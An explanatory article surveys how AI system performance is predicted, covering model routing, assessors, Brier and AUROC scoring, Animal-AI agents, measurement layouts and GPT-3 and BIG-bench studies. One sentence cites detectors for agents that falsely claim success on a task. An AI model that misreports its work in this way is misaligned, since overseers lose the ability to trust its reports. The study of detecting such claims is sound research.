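# Which inputs predict how an AI system will perform: descriptions of the system, the task, the user and the setting

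## What a predictor of AI performance is told, and how it is tested

Performance prediction for AI systems means estimating, before a system runs, whether it will do a given piece of work correctly or safely. It is useful in ordinary decisions. Suppose an insurance company can use either a small, cheap language model or a large, expensive one, and a clerk asks for the cancellation terms in a forty-page contract. A person or a program has to decide which model gets the request. It would help to know how often the contract's clauses refer to one another, how each model did on similar contracts last month, whether the model can search the document or has to read all of it at once, and whether the clerk reads contracts well enough to notice a wrong answer.

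Engineers call this decision model routing. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) derive the best possible rule for it in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*. The rule adds each model's expected error on the request to its price multiplied by a constant that expresses how much money matters, then picks the model with the lowest total. The price is public, but the expected error has to come from a predictor. The predictor can be a person, a formula or a trained model, and it can use only the information it receives.

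### Instance, system and user

Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, set out a notation that fits this decision and many others. An instance *i* is a single question, job or episode that somebody gives to an AI system *s*, and *u* is the user. The predictor takes all three and outputs a probability for *V*, the validity of the outcome, which can mean correctness, safety, a game score or the energy consumed. In the simplest case *V* is 1 for a valid outcome and 0 for an invalid one, so the prediction is a single number, p̂(V = 1 | i, s, u), which might be 0.83 for the small model, this contract and this clerk.

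That number estimates whether the system's output will be valid, not what the output will say. The paper calls estimating validity the "alt" problem and turning *i* into an output the "base" problem. They can differ greatly in difficulty. If a classifier gives every case the same label, anyone can predict its output, but predicting where the output is wrong means finding the right label for every case, which is the original classification problem. With a marketing speech, the reverse can be true. Nobody can foresee the wording, and the client may want it that way, but a predictor could still estimate well whether the speech will contain something offensive.

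A language model can also estimate its own success, either through the probabilities it assigns to its words or by writing down a percentage. This usually requires running the model, which routing tries to avoid, and it makes no use of other systems' results. Training can also make the estimate worse. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI found that fine-tuning a model on human preferences made its probabilities considerably less reliable. *RPRA* (2026) asked models to predict, before answering, how a judge model would score them. Accuracy varied greatly between datasets, and the smaller models typically did no better than random guessing. As a remedy, the paper proposed giving each model a report card of its past scores by dataset.

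An *anticipative* predictor works before the system runs. A *reactive* predictor, such as a content filter, assesses the output before anyone relies on it. Assessing a finished output is easier, but by then the company using the system has paid for the run, and an agent may already have taken an action such as sending an email.

### Names and descriptions

An input feature is a piece of information given to the predictor. Some features describe the instance, such as the length of the contract or an embedding of the request, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Other features are ratings of how much reasoning or specialist knowledge the instance demands, as used in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The correct answer cannot be a feature because, as Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo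 (2024) observe in *100 instances is all you need*, it isn't available in practice, when people ask the model because they don't have the answer.

Context features describe the user and the conditions of use, such as the clerk's expertise, the available tools, a time limit, or a cap on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The notation has a letter for the user but none for tools and limits. One could count these as part of *s*, because they usually belong to the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and limits. But keeping them separate is useful because the same model may later run under different limits. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a software company that wants to know how many working hours a programming assistant will save over six months. The inputs include the programmers' profiles, the tasks and the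 details of the assistant.

The features that describe the system need more care because a system's name, unlike a description of it, doesn't help predict how a new system will perform. A simple router of the kind Jitkrittum and colleagues discuss computes the predicted error of model *m* on request *x* as **w**ₘ · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the embedding of the request and **w**ₘ is a list of weights fitted to that model's past results. The label *m* is a system identifier that the router uses to look up the weights, and a newly released model has none. Encoding the name as a row of zeros with a single 1 doesn't help, since the position of the 1 for the new model never occurred in training. The paper compares this to the cold-start problem in recommender systems, where a new user or item has no ratings on which to base recommendations.

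A system descriptor is a property that a new model also has, such as its parameter count, training compute or past scores. With a descriptor Ψ(h) for each model *h*, a single function F(Φ(x), Ψ(h)) can make predictions for all models, including ones created after it was fitted. To build their descriptor, Jitkrittum and colleagues group a large number of prompts into clusters of similar text, run each new model on a small labelled set of prompts, and record its error rate in every cluster. When a request arrives, the router finds its cluster and looks up each model's error rate there. Adding a model requires running it on the small set but not retraining the router.

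A descriptor can even be a paragraph of prose. *Router-R1* (2025) trains a language model to pass questions on to other models, then adds two unfamiliar models to the pool with a text description of each. Average scores on four benchmarks held steady or rose slightly without retraining. This is encouraging, but only the slight rise is evidence that the descriptions helped, because scores would also have held steady if the router had seldom called the new models.

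A descriptor may extend to new systems, but this is not guaranteed. If every model in the training data has between 7 and 13 billion parameters, no data support the fitted relation between size and success at 400 billion. If parameter count is the only descriptor, the predictor treats two models of equal size from different firms identically, however much they differ in other ways.

### Assessors

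*Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) gave the name "assessor" to a predictor that learns from evaluation results. An assessor is a model R̂(r | π, μ) that estimates the probability of a result *r* for a system with profile π in a problem situation μ. To build one, researchers run the AI system on test questions that were not used in its training and mark every answer. They then train a second model to predict the marks from features of the question and the system. This assessor can estimate the result on a new question without running the original system. The paper's title is deliberately provocative because training a model on its own test data is normally a serious error, whereas an assessor is trained on another system's test data.

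The 2022 paper proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. It objected to benchmark averages because they give no detail about how a system will behave on a new problem. An assessor provides that detail but does not necessarily explain its predictions. *Beyond the high score* (2025) points out that the most effective fitting methods, such as XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), do not by themselves show how each feature influenced the estimate. They can also learn implausible patterns, such as a system succeeding on easy and hard instances but failing on those in between.

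### Scoring four predictions

Suppose an assessor predicts the small model's success on four of the clerk's requests, and the company later checks the answers. The figures are invented.

| Request | Predicted chance of success | Outcome | Squared gap | Same prediction, halved | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
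| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mean | | | 0.175 | | 0.231 |

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between prediction and outcome, here 0.175, and lower is better. Whether 0.175 is good depends on how often the system succeeds. A predictor that always gives the average success rate *q* scores q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when half the requests succeed but 0.0475 when 95% do. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) point out in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for predictors of language-model success, that this makes Brier scores hard to compare across systems. They add a rescaled version, Winkler's score, which is 0 for this constant predictor and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the system.

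AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table has two successes and two failures, which makes four success-failure pairs. The success has the higher prediction in three of the four, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair of request 3, a success predicted at 0.6, and request 2, a failure predicted at 0.7.

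Halving every prediction leaves the order alone, and the AUROC stays at 0.75, while the Brier score worsens to 0.231. What has gone wrong is calibration. To compute a calibration error, one sorts the predictions into bands, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. With one band above 0.5 and one below, the original predictions have an error of 0.10. The halved ones all fall into the lower band, where they average 0.30 against a success rate of 0.50, an error of 0.20. (Four predictions are far too few for this in earnest, and with real data the choice of bands affects the result.)

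The right measure depends on the decision. A company that wants to send the riskiest tenth of its requests to a human only needs the predictor to rank requests correctly by risk. It needs accurate probabilities if it weighs expected error against price, as the routing rule does.

### Equal averages, unequal predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the role of input features with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have a success rate of 62.5%, but they fail under different combinations of road windingness and fog. Windingness alone is enough to predict system A's performance well, and fogginess alone is enough for system B. Predicting the performance of C and D requires both features. For E and F, even both features together are of little use to simple predictors.

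If each trip counts as either a success or a failure, a predictor given only the average success rate predicts 0.625 every time and gets a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, about 0.234, for each of the six cars. If A's failures begin sharply once roads are winding enough, adding a road map brings the predictor's score for A close to zero. The same map doesn't help with B unless winding roads also tend to be foggy. A passenger comparing success rates would see no difference between A and B, even though predicting whether a trip will succeed requires a road map for A and a weather forecast for B.

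The paper turns this into a definition. The unpredictability of a system is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a given family can reach:

$$Q_b=\min_{\hat p\,\in\,F_b}\ \text{average of}\ S\big(\hat p(V{=}1\mid i,s,u),\ v\big)$$

The average is over the combinations of instance, system and user that occur in use, weighted by how often each occurs, and over the possible outcomes *v* of each combination, weighted by their true probabilities. The predictor p̂ estimates these probabilities, and *S* penalises the gap between the estimate and the actual outcome, for example by squaring it, as the Brier score does. The minimum is the score of the best predictor in the family *F* with a budget *b*, which may limit the number of features, the training data or the computing power. A fuller version of the formula lets the predictor use all earlier interactions and predict outcomes over a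 future period. Estimating how dependent a user will become on a chatbot, for example, would require this version.

Unpredictability in this sense always depends on the family of functions used to make the predictions. In the driving example, these are logistic functions, S-shaped curves that turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. When the function can use only one feature, unpredictability is low for A and B and higher for C and D. With two features, C and D become predictable as well. E and F might become predictable with a more flexible family or a feature that nobody has recorded, or they might remain unpredictable.

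A high score can thus have different causes, which cannot be identified from the score alone. The paper's example of pure chance is a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible prediction, 0.7, gets a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no further information can reduce. The same score can arise for a translation system that always succeeds on Spanish texts and always fails on Basque ones, if 70% of the texts are in Spanish. A predictor without access to the language can do no better than predict 0.7 each time, which also scores 0.21. If the predictor is given the language, its score drops to zero.

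Repeating a run can help tell these cases apart. If twenty runs of the same text under the same conditions give a mix of successes and failures, the outcome depends partly on chance. Twenty identical results suggest a missing feature or a family too simple to use the features it has. Pacchiardi and colleagues make the related point that uncertainty that first looks like chance can turn out to be a pattern nobody had found.

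Predictability does not justify every loss of accuracy, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two hypothetical systems. One answers 66% of questions correctly, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. The other answers only 50% correctly, but its assessor predicts better, with a score of 0.029. The less accurate system is more useful if the user can reject the questions it is predicted to fail and will tolerate few errors among the rest.

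### Five ways to withhold data

Each of these scores also depends on which results the researchers held out of training. The results can be arranged in a table with one row per run, recording the instance, the system, the user and the outcome. Splitting the rows differently between training and testing creates different tests, and a predictor can pass one and fail another.

The most common test, called in-distribution, holds out random instances, so the test questions come from the same tasks, systems and users as the training questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues ran this test on MMLU-Pro, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 492 pairings of a language model and an assessor that received only the text of the question. Most assessors performed close to chance, and a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. Even a predictor that scores higher may have learned little about individual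 questions. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) used RouterBench, which pools 34,771 prompts from seven benchmarks with the results of 11 models. On average, 95.5% of the 100 training prompts nearest to a given prompt came from the same benchmark as that prompt. Sending each prompt to the model that did best on its benchmark was competitive with more elaborate routers.

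A random split can also put the same question in both the training and test data when many systems have answered it. Whether this matters depends on what the predictor is for. Item response theory, a method from human testing that estimates each question's difficulty, can make predictions only for questions that some system has already answered.

Withholding a whole task makes the test harder. For example, one might train a predictor on every subject in an exam collection except law, then test it on law. The predictor cannot use the models' record on legal questions, but the answer format and the marking are still familiar. If a whole benchmark is withheld, the format and marking are unfamiliar too. When Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on MMLU-Pro and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the results got worse, especially in calibration.

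Torti and colleagues withheld each of RouterBench's seven benchmarks from training in turn. They scored routers by the quality of the chosen answers minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 sizes of penalty. A router that chose models by their results on the 100 training prompts nearest in meaning scored 0.6615, while always using the single model that did best in training scored 0.6618. With a prompt's own benchmark withheld, its neighbours came mostly from one other benchmark with a similar topic or format, which was rarely the one whose results would have been most useful. The researchers then kept the neighbour rule but replaced the embedding of meaning with the internal state of a small language model after it had processed the prompt. The score rose to 0.7007. They had chosen which layer of that model to use after exploring RouterBench itself, so the gain on a second collection, SPROUT,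 from 0.7529 to 0.7731, is more reliable evidence that the change of input improved routing.

To test whether a predictor works on new systems, researchers withhold all rows of data for some models. Jitkrittum and colleagues did this with 112 language models, training on a random two thirds and routing only among the rest. Their cluster error rates gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than the other methods they compared. Reactive predictors have passed similar tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes detectors that examine a finished run for signs that an agent has falsely claimed success. With one model withheld at a time, the detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.913 on one benchmark and 0.856 on another. However, they could use the agent's actions and closing words, which an anticipative predictor never has.

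A test on withheld models is less strict when similar models remain in the training data. Public collections contain many near copies. The 41 models in *PredictaBoard*, for example, include three successive versions of one 7-billion-parameter chat model and four variants of another. If one version is withheld while the others stay in the training data, the result is weak evidence of how well the predictor would work on a model from a new family. In use, the models are also rarely the only thing that changes. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) criticises routers for being fitted to one set of queries and one pool of models, when tasks, models and operating conditions all change.

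The remaining cut withholds whole groups of users. An assessor trained on sessions with the insurance company's lawyers might rate a request as safe because lawyers phrase such requests precisely and catch the occasional slip, but a customer on the company's website does neither. Random withholding would never reveal this problem, because lawyers would appear on both sides of the cut, and withholding tasks or models would not reveal it either. The test requires results that record who was asking, so it can't be run on collections such as MMLU-Pro and RouterBench, whose questions aren't linked to users.

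## Game-playing agents: three physical features of the task

The simplest case has an agent, a task and a result, but no human user. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019, developers entered agents that had to reach a reward in a simulated three-dimensional arena. An agent received an image of the scene, its own velocity and its current points, and it could move forwards or backwards or turn left or right. Its points fell steadily until it reached the reward. The organisers adapted almost all of the 300 tasks from research on animal cognition, made three variants of each, and kept them secret until the competition ended.

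Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, tried to predict whether a particular agent would complete a particular task. They used 68 agents, most trained by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with a neural network), and 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the reward lies in an open arena. They described each task by five features. Three should affect difficulty: the reward's size, its distance, and whether it starts in front of the agent or behind it. The other two, its colour and whether it is on the left or the right, should not.

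No single feature correlated strongly with success. The correlation was −0.20 for distance, −0.19 for a reward behind the agent and −0.13 for a small reward. Distant rewards also tended to be behind the agent, with a correlation of 0.66 between distance and position.

### Five predictors

The researchers fitted their predictors to 75% of the results and tested them on the remaining 25%, with the same agents in both parts.

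| What the predictor used | Brier score | Wrong yes-or-no predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: always predict success | 0.453 | 45.3% |
| Success rate of all agents together | 0.248 | 48.0% |
| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 | 33.6% |
| Agent identifier and all task features | 0.148 | 19.7% |
| Agent identifier, reward size, distance, front or behind | 0.154 | 20.6% |

The first two rows both follow from the agents' overall success rate, which was 54.7% in the test cases. Always predicting success is therefore wrong 45.3% of the time, and giving the overall rate as a probability scores 0.547 × 0.453, or 0.248. For the last two rows, the researchers used C5.0, a program that builds a decision tree to sort cases by a series of questions, such as whether the reward is farther away than a certain distance.

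Predicting with each agent's own success rate instead of the overall rate lowers the Brier score by 0.072. Adding the three task features lowers it by another 0.022. So about 77% of the total gain of 0.094 comes from knowing the agent and 23% from knowing the task. If all the task features are used instead of just three, the task's share is 28%.

These shares depend on the order in which the predictor receives the inputs. Burnell and colleagues did not report a tree with task features and no identifier, so readers cannot calculate the gain in the opposite order. The last step also replaced an average with a decision tree, which could learn that one agent copes badly with distance and another with small rewards. Some of the gain attributed to the task therefore comes from information about the agents.

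The agent's share is also large because the agents' success rates varied so much. The gain of 0.072 is roughly the variance of those rates, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. If all 68 agents had been equally successful, using each agent's own rate instead of the overall rate would have gained nothing, and any improvement would have had to come from the tasks.

The task features cut the errors in yes-or-no predictions from 33.6% to 20.6%, but this drop probably overstates their value. The predictors based on success rates seem to have guessed at random in proportion to the rate, which would explain why the overall rate produced more errors than always predicting success. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, randomly guessing "success" in 70% of cases is wrong 42% of the time, while always guessing "success" is wrong only 30% of the time. The random guessing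 doesn't affect the Brier scores.

The features that should not matter improved the score slightly, from 0.154 to 0.148. Across all agents, the side the reward was on had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. But the agent Sparklemotion did fairly well when the reward was on its left and badly when it was on its right. If other agents have the opposite preference, the effects cancel out in the pooled data, and the side helps predict success only if the predictor's inputs also identify the agent.

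### A weaker agent that was harder to predict

Burnell and colleagues plotted each agent's success rate on a grid of reward size and distance to show how regular its failures were. An agent called Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close and failed when they were small or distant. Another agent, Sparklemotion, had successes and failures scattered over the whole grid. The researchers suggested that Juohmaru might be the better agent to deploy, because its limits were known.

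The underlying studies do not support the trade-off presented in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, with Sparklemotion as the more accurate agent and Juohmaru as the more predictable one. The 2022 study describes their success rates as similar. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) analysed 69 simple tasks from the same competition and reported success rates of 54% for Juohmaru and 36% for Sparklemotion. On those tasks, Juohmaru was both more accurate and more regular.

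Another agent, y.yang, is a better candidate for the trade-off. It succeeded on 70% of the 69 tasks, but when rewards were small, its failures showed no clear relation to distance. These irregular failures don't necessarily make y.yang harder to predict than Juohmaru. A constant prediction of 0.7 for y.yang would have a Brier score of 0.21, while a constant prediction of 0.54 for Juohmaru would have a score of 0.248. Juohmaru is easier to predict only if using the task features brings its error below y.yang's.

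### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues proposed the measurement layout, a predictor that also estimates an agent's abilities. It is a network of formulas in which researchers specify by hand how a task's demands and an agent's abilities combine to produce success or failure. The abilities cannot be observed directly, so researchers use Bayesian inference to estimate them from the agent's results on tasks with known demands. They then use the same formulas and these estimates to predict the agent's chance of success on a new task.

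For the navigation tasks, the layout has two abilities, navigation and vision. It also has a preference for left or right and a noise level, which covers whatever the other parts leave unexplained. The central formulas are:

$$P_{\text{nav}}=\sigma\big(A_{\text{nav}}-d\,(1+\tfrac{1}{2}b)+r\,x\big)$$

$$P_{\text{see}}=\sigma\big(A_{\text{see}}-z\big)$$

$$P_{\text{success}}=(1-n)\,P_{\text{nav}}\,P_{\text{see}}+n\,c$$

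The *A* terms are the agent's abilities. The distance *d* runs from 0 to 5.3, and *b* is 0 for a reward in front, 0.5 for one at the side and 1 for one behind. The side *x* is −1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for neither, and *r* is the agent's preference for one side. Smaller rewards have a higher size demand *z*, up to 1.9. The noise level is *n*, and the constant *c* is set to 1 minus the agent's average success rate. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which equals 0.5 at zero.

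Suppose a fairly large reward (*z* = 0.5) lies directly behind Juohmaru at a distance of 2. The average estimates for this agent are 2.50 for navigation, 0.92 for vision and 0.26 for noise. Because the reward is behind, the distance counts one and a half times, as 3. Navigation ability falls short of this by 0.5, which gives a 38% chance of getting there. Vision exceeds its demand by 0.42, which gives a 60% chance of seeing the reward. The layout multiplies the two, because good eyesight cannot make up for an inability to move to the right place, and the product is 23%. Mixing in the noise term raises the final prediction to 29%. With the same reward in front of the agent, the prediction would be 40%. (The full calculation averages over all plausible abilities, so its results would differ a little.)

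Ability here means the demand level at which the agent succeeds at one component of the task half the time. When the distance equals Juohmaru's navigation ability, *P*<sub>nav</sub> is 0.5, but the overall chance of success is lower because the agent may also fail to see the reward.

The program first treats every permitted value of an ability as equally plausible, then gives more weight to values that make the agent's actual results likely. One failure on a small, distant reward could be due to poor vision or poor navigation. If the agent reaches large rewards at the same distance, navigation is probably not at fault, and the estimate for vision falls. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. With only 69 tasks, the estimates remain rough. The estimate of Juohmaru's navigation ability, for example, has a standard deviation of 1.08 on a scale that ends at 5.3.

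The researchers tested the layouts by withholding a random 20% of the tasks, repeating this 15 times and averaging the Brier scores. The layouts predicted better than each agent's own success rate for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. Outside that range there is less variation to explain, and the published formulas may also limit the predictions. Visual ability cannot exceed 1.9, and σ(1.9) is 0.87, so the layout can't predict much more than an 87% chance of success for a low-noise agent, even with the largest reward right in front of it, although the agent Ironbar succeeded on 99% of the tasks.

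### What the layout leaves out

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition's agents, so the researchers also ran a trial with 30 invented agents. One team designed these agents and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks, many of which tested object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. A second team built a layout and tried to infer the agents' abilities without knowing their designs. Its descriptions of the agents were correct in about 75% of cases, and the layout predicted withheld results better than the agents' average success rates did.

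Many of the errors came from missing inputs. One agent usually failed when a screen in the arena was bright green. The second team had left colour out of its layout, so the failures looked like a slight weakness with lava. Another agent understood object permanence only in tasks modelled on a test with cups. The layout had no feature for the type of task, so the agent appeared to lack object permanence and to have trouble with platforms. The typical error in estimating object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout.

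The second team also failed to identify two agents that just went to where they had last seen the reward. This rule looks like object permanence in most tasks but leads the agent into lava in a few. Those few tasks distinguish the rule from object permanence, but the layout gave them no extra weight.

Building a layout takes a lot of expert work. Someone has to decide which features matter, record them for every task, choose a scale for each ability, and write the formulas, which includes judging whether strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another. The navigation layout needed four task features and two abilities, while the object-permanence layout needed nine features and seven abilities. The tasks must also vary enough to separate the possible causes of failure, so the object-permanence battery includes many tasks with a visible reward, which show whether an agent can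 handle ramps and lava. Burden and colleagues regard the need for detailed knowledge and well-designed tests as the method's biggest challenge. Language models can now rate some kinds of demand automatically, but a person still has to choose the scales.

### When other agents are part of the task

An agent acts alone in the Animal-AI arena, but in a team game the result also depends on the other players, who are a condition of use just as weather is for a self-driving car. One could give the predictor the line-up of both teams, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests for an online video game. Names don't help the predictor with players it hasn't seen, so the alternative is to describe what the other players require of the agent.

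*Beyond the high score* used this second approach on the Melting Pot contest, which tested how well agents cooperate. Each scenario combined a two-dimensional game world with a set of pre-programmed agents, the background population. The contestants' agents played alongside this population and were scored on their average return. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final phase used 51 scenarios that the organisers had held back. Most entries played each scenario 80 times, but eight weaker ones played each only 20.

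The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 cooperation demands. Some demands always occurred together, so the researchers removed the duplicates. They also dropped demands that were associated with higher scores, because a demand is supposed to make a task harder. Seven remained, including reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions, and being a visitor among established players. The predictor received only these seven inputs, without the identities of the other agents or a description of the game world.

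The researchers fitted a separate layout to each entry. Each layout predicts a score by multiplying seven factors, one for each possible demand. The factor is the entry's estimated ability to meet the demand if the demand is present, and a "base chance", the same for all seven demands, if it is absent. One entry from Team 1 had a base chance of 0.84 and a reciprocity ability of 0.42. With no demands present, its predicted score is 0.84 to the seventh power, or about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, one factor changes to 0.42 and the prediction drops to about 0.14.

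For comparison, the researchers trained three assessors on the same seven inputs: linear regression, XGBoost and tabPFN, a neural network designed for small tables. For most entries, both the assessors and the layouts predicted scores better than a constant guess of the entry's mean score. XGBoost and tabPFN were slightly more accurate than linear regression and the layouts, but the layouts' hand-written formulas also provide estimates of ability. For several entries, no method predicted well. The researchers interpreted abilities only where the layout explained more than 25% of the variance in scores.

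The test was also easy. The researchers averaged the scores over blocks of five games, which gave 816 rows for most entries, and used 653 rows for training and 163 for testing. Each scenario supplied 16 rows, and 653 is not a multiple of 16, so at least one scenario must have had rows in both sets. If they split the rows at random, nearly every test row came from a scenario that was also in the training data. Good results on such a split don't show that the seven demands would predict scores with unfamiliar partners.

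The layouts showed differences between entries that average scores don't. High-scoring entries tended to have a high base chance, meaning they did well when cooperation wasn't required. Some lower-scoring entries had better estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. The winning entry used rules written by hand for particular game worlds. Its average score would be a poor guide to its performance when success depends on cooperating with strangers.

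### An agent that never competed

For an agent new to the Animal-AI tasks, a predictor that relies on agent identifiers could use the overall success rate of 54.7% as its prediction. If the agent matched Ironbar's 99% success rate, this prediction would have a Brier score of about 0.21, compared with 0.01 for predicting the agent's true success rate. The task features might help a little by marking some tasks as hard for most agents, but the study did not test them without the identifier.

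Measurement layouts have the same limitation before the new agent has run. Each layout describes one agent, and without that agent's results, every ability level in the permitted range is equally plausible. But a layout needs no results from other agents, so running the new agent on a varied set of tasks is enough to profile it.

Even a few trial runs would improve the prediction. If the prediction is the average of *k* runs on randomly chosen tasks, its expected Brier score is roughly 0.176 × (1 + 1/*k*), assuming the newcomer resembles the earlier entrants. Three runs would give about 0.235, which is better than the 0.248 from using the overall success rate, and ten would give about 0.194.

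Burden and colleagues knew nothing about how the developers had designed the 68 Animal-AI entrants, so they had no system descriptors that might have let them predict a particular entrant's performance before its first run.

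## Language models described by size, family and prompt

The developers of early large language models usually published each model's parameter count, a type of system descriptor that was missing for the Animal-AI entrants. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) used parameter count to predict whether a model would clean up a piece of data correctly. They mainly studied four versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Those models are now outdated for this work, but the study is still useful because it compared how well ten sets of inputs predicted the same results.

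Data cleaning here means jobs such as putting a column of dates into one format. The user converts a few rows by hand, and these go into the prompt as worked examples, followed by the row the model should convert. An output counts as correct only if it matches the target exactly. In an earlier test the paper cites, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose with the number of examples, from 56% with one to 68% with four and almost 90% with ten.

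The assessor was a random forest, which combines the results of 100 decision trees. Zhou and colleagues trained it on the results of the four GPT-3 models and 22 models from Google's BIG-G series, which ranged from 2 million to 128 billion parameters. For each run, the assessor could receive the model's identifier, parameter count and architecture, and the number of worked examples. A program reduced each string in the prompt to 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether the string contains an @ sign or starts with a digit, and the assessor received these features instead of the text. A prompt with two examples has five strings (two inputs, two outputs and the new row), which makes 270 features.

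The researchers withheld each test row for all models at once, so the assessor's training data included no model's results on that row. But the test rows came from the same 119 tasks as the training rows, and all 26 models appeared in both sets.

### Rejecting requests before the model runs

For comparison, the researchers used GPT-3's own confidence, meaning the probability that the model assigned to its output.

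| GPT-3 model | Parameters | Average success rate | Brier score of assessor | Brier score of own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | 52.4% | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 58.0% | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 68.9% | 0.125 | 0.096 |

The model's own confidence was the better predictor every time, but it is only available after the model has run. The assessor, a random forest, needs only about 1,450 simple comparisons per prediction. Most of its disadvantage also looks repairable. A Brier score, where lower is better, can be split into a calibration loss and a remainder that reflects how well the predictions separate successes from failures. Over all four models together, the assessor scored 0.135 and the models' confidence 0.110, and calibration accounts for 0.019 of the 0.025 difference. Zhou and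 colleagues suggest adjusting the assessor's probabilities after training, but they left this for later work.

Rejecting every GPT-3 request to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success removed 5,340 requests, about 22% of the total, including 46% of the failures. It also removed 226 of the 13,707 correct answers, or 1.6% (the paper says about 1.5%). The success rate among the remaining requests was 69%, up from 55%.

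Of the 5,340 requests rejected at the 1% threshold, 4.2% would have succeeded, so the assessor's lowest probability estimates were too low. A company that needs to limit the number of lost answers would have to choose the threshold by checking past results.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses this case as an example, in which a data science team also wants to find the cheapest suitable model for each request. An assessor given system features could in principle find that model, but Zhou and colleagues tested only the rejection rule.

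### Ten sets of inputs

All ten sets included the 54 text features. Seven had Brier scores between 0.126 and 0.130, and the other three between 0.167 and 0.170. Adding either the parameter count or the system identifier produced the large improvement. Both indicate a model's scale, which correlated strongly with success. The parameter count improved predictions slightly more than the identifier did. Adding the architecture, prompt template or stated number of examples had little effect on the scores.

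The identifier did so well only because every test model was also in the training data. The parameter count might still have helped for a model outside the 26 in the study, but the study didn't hold out any models to test this.

The result for the number of examples is misleading, since the assessor could already infer this number from how many strings the prompt contained. The number may have been one of the most important inputs. Davinci's success rate had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across the numbers of examples. If each number was equally common, a predictor using only this number would have a Brier score of about 0.15 for Davinci, compared with 0.214 for a constant prediction and 0.125 for the full assessor. By this rough calculation, the number of examples could account for well over half of the assessor's gain for Davinci and about half of its gain for Ada.

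A constant prediction for all 26 models would score about 0.25. The text features, which implicitly include the number of examples, therefore lowered the score by about 0.08, and information about the model's scale lowered it by another 0.04. In the Animal-AI study, knowing the agent helped more than knowing the task features, but the predictor received the agent's success rate before the task features.

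### Filling gaps in a table of scores

*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) predicted a model's average score on a whole task, rather than single answers as the data-cleaning assessor did. A developer might want to know this score before paying for a full evaluation. The study used 56,143 records from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers. The records cover 313 tasks and 51 models from six families, including GPT-3, three kinds of BIG-G and Google's PaLM. The prompts contained zero, one, two, three or five worked examples.

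In one record, a PaLM model with 64 billion parameters scores 0.23 at describing lines of code, with two examples in the prompt. The researchers convert this record into a row of roughly 380 numbers for the predictor. Six columns represent the model families, with a 1 for PaLM and 0 for the others. Another 51 columns mark the exact model in the same way, 313 mark the task, and a few mark the scoring method. The number of examples has one column. Size has six: the total parameter count, the count without the embedding layers, a version matched for the amount of computation, and the logarithms of all three.

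The researchers measured accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the predictor's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average score. Like Winkler's score, R² is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect prediction. They tried several kinds of predictor and withheld the records in increasingly large blocks.

| Withheld from training | R², neural network | R², boosted decision trees | R², sum of model and task effects |
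|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| All results of one model on one task | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| All results of one family on one task | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| A third of the families on a third of the tasks | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

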